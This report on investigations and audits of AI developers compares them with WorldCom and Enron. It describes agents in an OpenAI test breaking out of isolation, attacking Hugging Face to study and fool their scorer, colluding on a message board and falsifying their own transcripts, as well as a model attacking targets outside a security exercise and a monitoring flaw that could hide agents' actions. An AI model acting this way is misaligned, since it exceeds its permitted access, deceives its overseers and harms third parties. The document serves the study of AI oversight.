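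Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's aims in either direction. It had only three days for testing and could see the model's reasoning on two of them. It had to use GPT-5.5 for comparison because OpenAI had not given it access to Sol's reasoning. Logs and internal states therefore mainly help the developer, who decides how much of them an outside auditor can see.

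Overseers can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real work. When OpenAI replayed its employees' tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in only 9.6 per cent of cases, though that was still more than Sol's 2.8 per cent. Another AI model, asked to tell the replays from the originals, mistook Astra's replay for the original 42.6 per cent of the time; guessing would give 50 per cent. When OpenAI excluded every task in which Astra or Sol had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, so the recognition that the models wrote down does not explain the difference.

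Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it treats the harm as imaginary. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it. Astra often reasoned that everything might be simulated. It was right in this case, but the Institute pointed out that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

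## Investigations of AI agents and audits of their developers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, though nobody had told them to. No researcher had designed this misconduct, unlike the deceptions planted in laboratory tests, so investigators had to work out what had happened from the records, as investigators did at WorldCom.

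### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a practice program through one particular flaw. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

Some agents found they could leave messages for one another on a system meant for downloading software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this message board by 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

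Many of these agents had tasks they could not do. In its own technical report, OpenAI said that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The agents were in much the same position as WorldCom CFO Scott Sullivan in a bad quarter, because an honest result would have counted as a failure.

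### Two months of warnings

In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and noticed that agents were reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving each other messages and probing the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software system. Staff then found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

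OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time, and that some of these signals look clearer in hindsight. But the staff who answered the June alert had already identified the message board, so hindsight weakens this finding less than it weakens the idea that WorldCom's directors might have questioned a spending chart. The alert was a red flag by Judge Cote's definition, since nobody who knew about it could still be confident that the agents were isolated. As at WorldCom, people low in the organisation had the information and those with the authority to act on it did not, though there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI was hiding it.

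Hugging Face noticed the attack first. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and said it had reported the break-in to law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

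On 19 July another security alert prompted OpenAI to investigate its own agents. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation, which suggested both companies were examining the same attack. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

### What the investigators could see

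OpenAI then let in three outside investigators. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra (who devised the comparison with an eight-year-old employer) work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

On the investigators' first visit, OpenAI gave them about 280 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, the investigators later picked random messages from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that its selection covered about 30 per cent of the activity. It then used a simpler search to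 supply a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. With these, the investigators traced 99 out of 100 random messages to a probable author.

Andersen could have used a similar check on its samples at WorldCom. The extra transcripts also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified some entries in their own transcripts. They found at least 96 transcripts with false entries, about 7 per cent of the total. All of these were small, obvious trials, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler falsification.

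They also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away. WorldCom's special committee had been unable to interview Ebbers or Sullivan either. But an investigator with access to the model could run it again in altered versions of the test to see what it would do under different conditions, which was impossible with Ebbers's decisions in 2001.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. This was somewhat as if WorldCom's special committee had hired some of the company's accountants to read the e-mails. The AI analysts produced more than a thousand pages, and one analyst overlooked a large amount of data. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One described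 an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had given the change an innocent label. The investigators did not catch any analyst lying, but they doubted that they would have noticed if one had.

### What the agents wanted

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's report also says that they were trying to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

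An AI analyst classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, so these percentages are weak evidence.

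A better reason to believe the agents' account is that they had little need to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the answers would have passed. An overseer should worry more about an agent that studies the scorer than about one that cheats on its task by stealing answers, because the first is learning to deceive whoever checks its work.

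The agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the attack was outside its task's scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found one agent that refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did, even though they had no jobs to lose, unlike WorldCom's accountants. Some reasoned that it wasn't their responsibility, and others saw no way to reach anyone.

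According to both reports, agents often reasoned about evading automated checks but rarely about deceiving people. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the outside investigators used OpenAI's model to search OpenAI's records.

The investigators could not establish why the main model behaved this way so readily. OpenAI's review found that cheating had become more common during training runs that contributed to the model, and that the training had sometimes rewarded it. This may be the most useful finding for preventing another attack, but no outsider checked it. METR had argued in July that a full investigation should trace misbehaviour back to training and assess whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reported that METR thought such an investigation could take weeks or months.

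### Who set the terms

OpenAI chose the investigators and the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. Those dates excluded the first message boards, in May, and the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's own network. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, none of which covered the company's safeguards or its response. The account of missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, as does the claim that a review system in its commercial products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

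METR took no fee, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. It depends on AI companies for access, much as Andersen depended on Enron and WorldCom for fees. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. Disclosing this pressure makes METR's report more credible, but METR is still subject to it.

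OpenAI could also delete any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators kept the right to say whether a deletion mattered, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. Even so, Jackson and Ford (2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying" in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

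WorldCom's special committee also worked for the company it was investigating, but a court-appointed examiner and monitor looked into WorldCom as well. A court may yet examine OpenAI, which California sued in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported the state attorney general's allegation that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit can let the state demand documents and sworn testimony, which METR cannot do.

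### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

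OpenAI had already tried such an arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each placed one researcher at the company to review the system that monitors its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak with some technical staff. They found a flaw that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring, as The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported on 22 October. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had deeper access than the Hugging Face investigators but less freedom to publish, because they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

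In November OpenAI announced agreements with the AI research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says these assessments support its commitments under the accord, so they are the best indication so far of what the accord means in practice. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, testing whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish findings.

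Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside team. It can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it selects the staff whom Apollo may interview. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to read its verdict with care, but the article takes these terms from the organisations' own announcements. AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. That concern could justify some limits on what evaluators publish or where they work next, but it is a poor reason to let the company choose which staff they interview.

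| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsiders | What they can see | Whom they tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI | Messages, transcripts and nine researchers | OpenAI, then the public after redactions |
| Pilot review of monitoring | OpenAI | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | OpenAI in full, the public in summary |
| Agreements of November 2026 | OpenAI | Different for each organisation | OpenAI, with public reports to follow |
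| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary for the audit | State officials, and the public after redactions |

### Audits required by law

In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law, SB 315, requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

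The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published with redactions, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. No outsider has had such a right under OpenAI's voluntary arrangements. According to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, the findings go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and the public gets a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

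But the developer still hires the auditor, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave that job to a public company's independent directors.

Lawyers disagree about how much the audit covers. Skadden describes an audit of the developer's compliance with the whole law and an assessment of its internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with one section, on the developer's published safety framework. The difference could matter a great deal because a yearly audit is unlikely to catch an attack that lasts a few days, but an auditor who tests internal controls could check whether an alert like the one on 27 June reaches someone who can stop the test.

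SB 315 may help with that problem in another way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers must let employees report concerns anonymously and must give directors a summary of the reports every quarter. Staff at WorldCom and Theranos had no such system. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of learning of it. A deadline like this would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI took far longer to link its agents to Hugging Face than the one day it then took to go public.

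Neither California nor New York requires independent audits. AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would create a public register of auditors. The register could help people find out who offers audits, but it would not by itself require a developer to hire an auditor or open its records.

### What to audit against

SB 315 borrows much of its design from financial auditing, including yearly visits by an independent firm to test whether the company does what it claims. Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from asking developers to document their precautions to asking them to show that the precautions work, and compares it with audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The law also borrows accountants' wording, requiring the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety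 Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

One objection to these audits is that AI auditors have no settled standards. Financial auditors test accounts against accounting principles and follow auditing standards. On DLA Piper's reading, SB 315 has AI auditors test a developer against a framework that the developer writes itself, in place of accounting principles. A developer could then pass by promising little, much as Enron might have passed if it had written its own accounting rules.

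How AI auditors should gather evidence is also unsettled. Wijk and colleagues had to devise many of their methods during the investigation. Mother Jones reported that Greenblatt later acknowledged a lack of good ways to understand what AI agents are doing, and why, when many work together. In October, METR proposed a method for assessing a developer's models that called for access to code and infrastructure similar to an employee's. OpenAI has said that METR's assessment will be less extensive than the proposal.

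The Enron case showed that settled standards would not be enough on their own, but some useful checks can be made before standards are settled. Whether agents that should be isolated can exchange messages is a factual question, and the two researchers in the pilot review found the flaw in OpenAI's monitoring without an agreed standard for such reviews. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.
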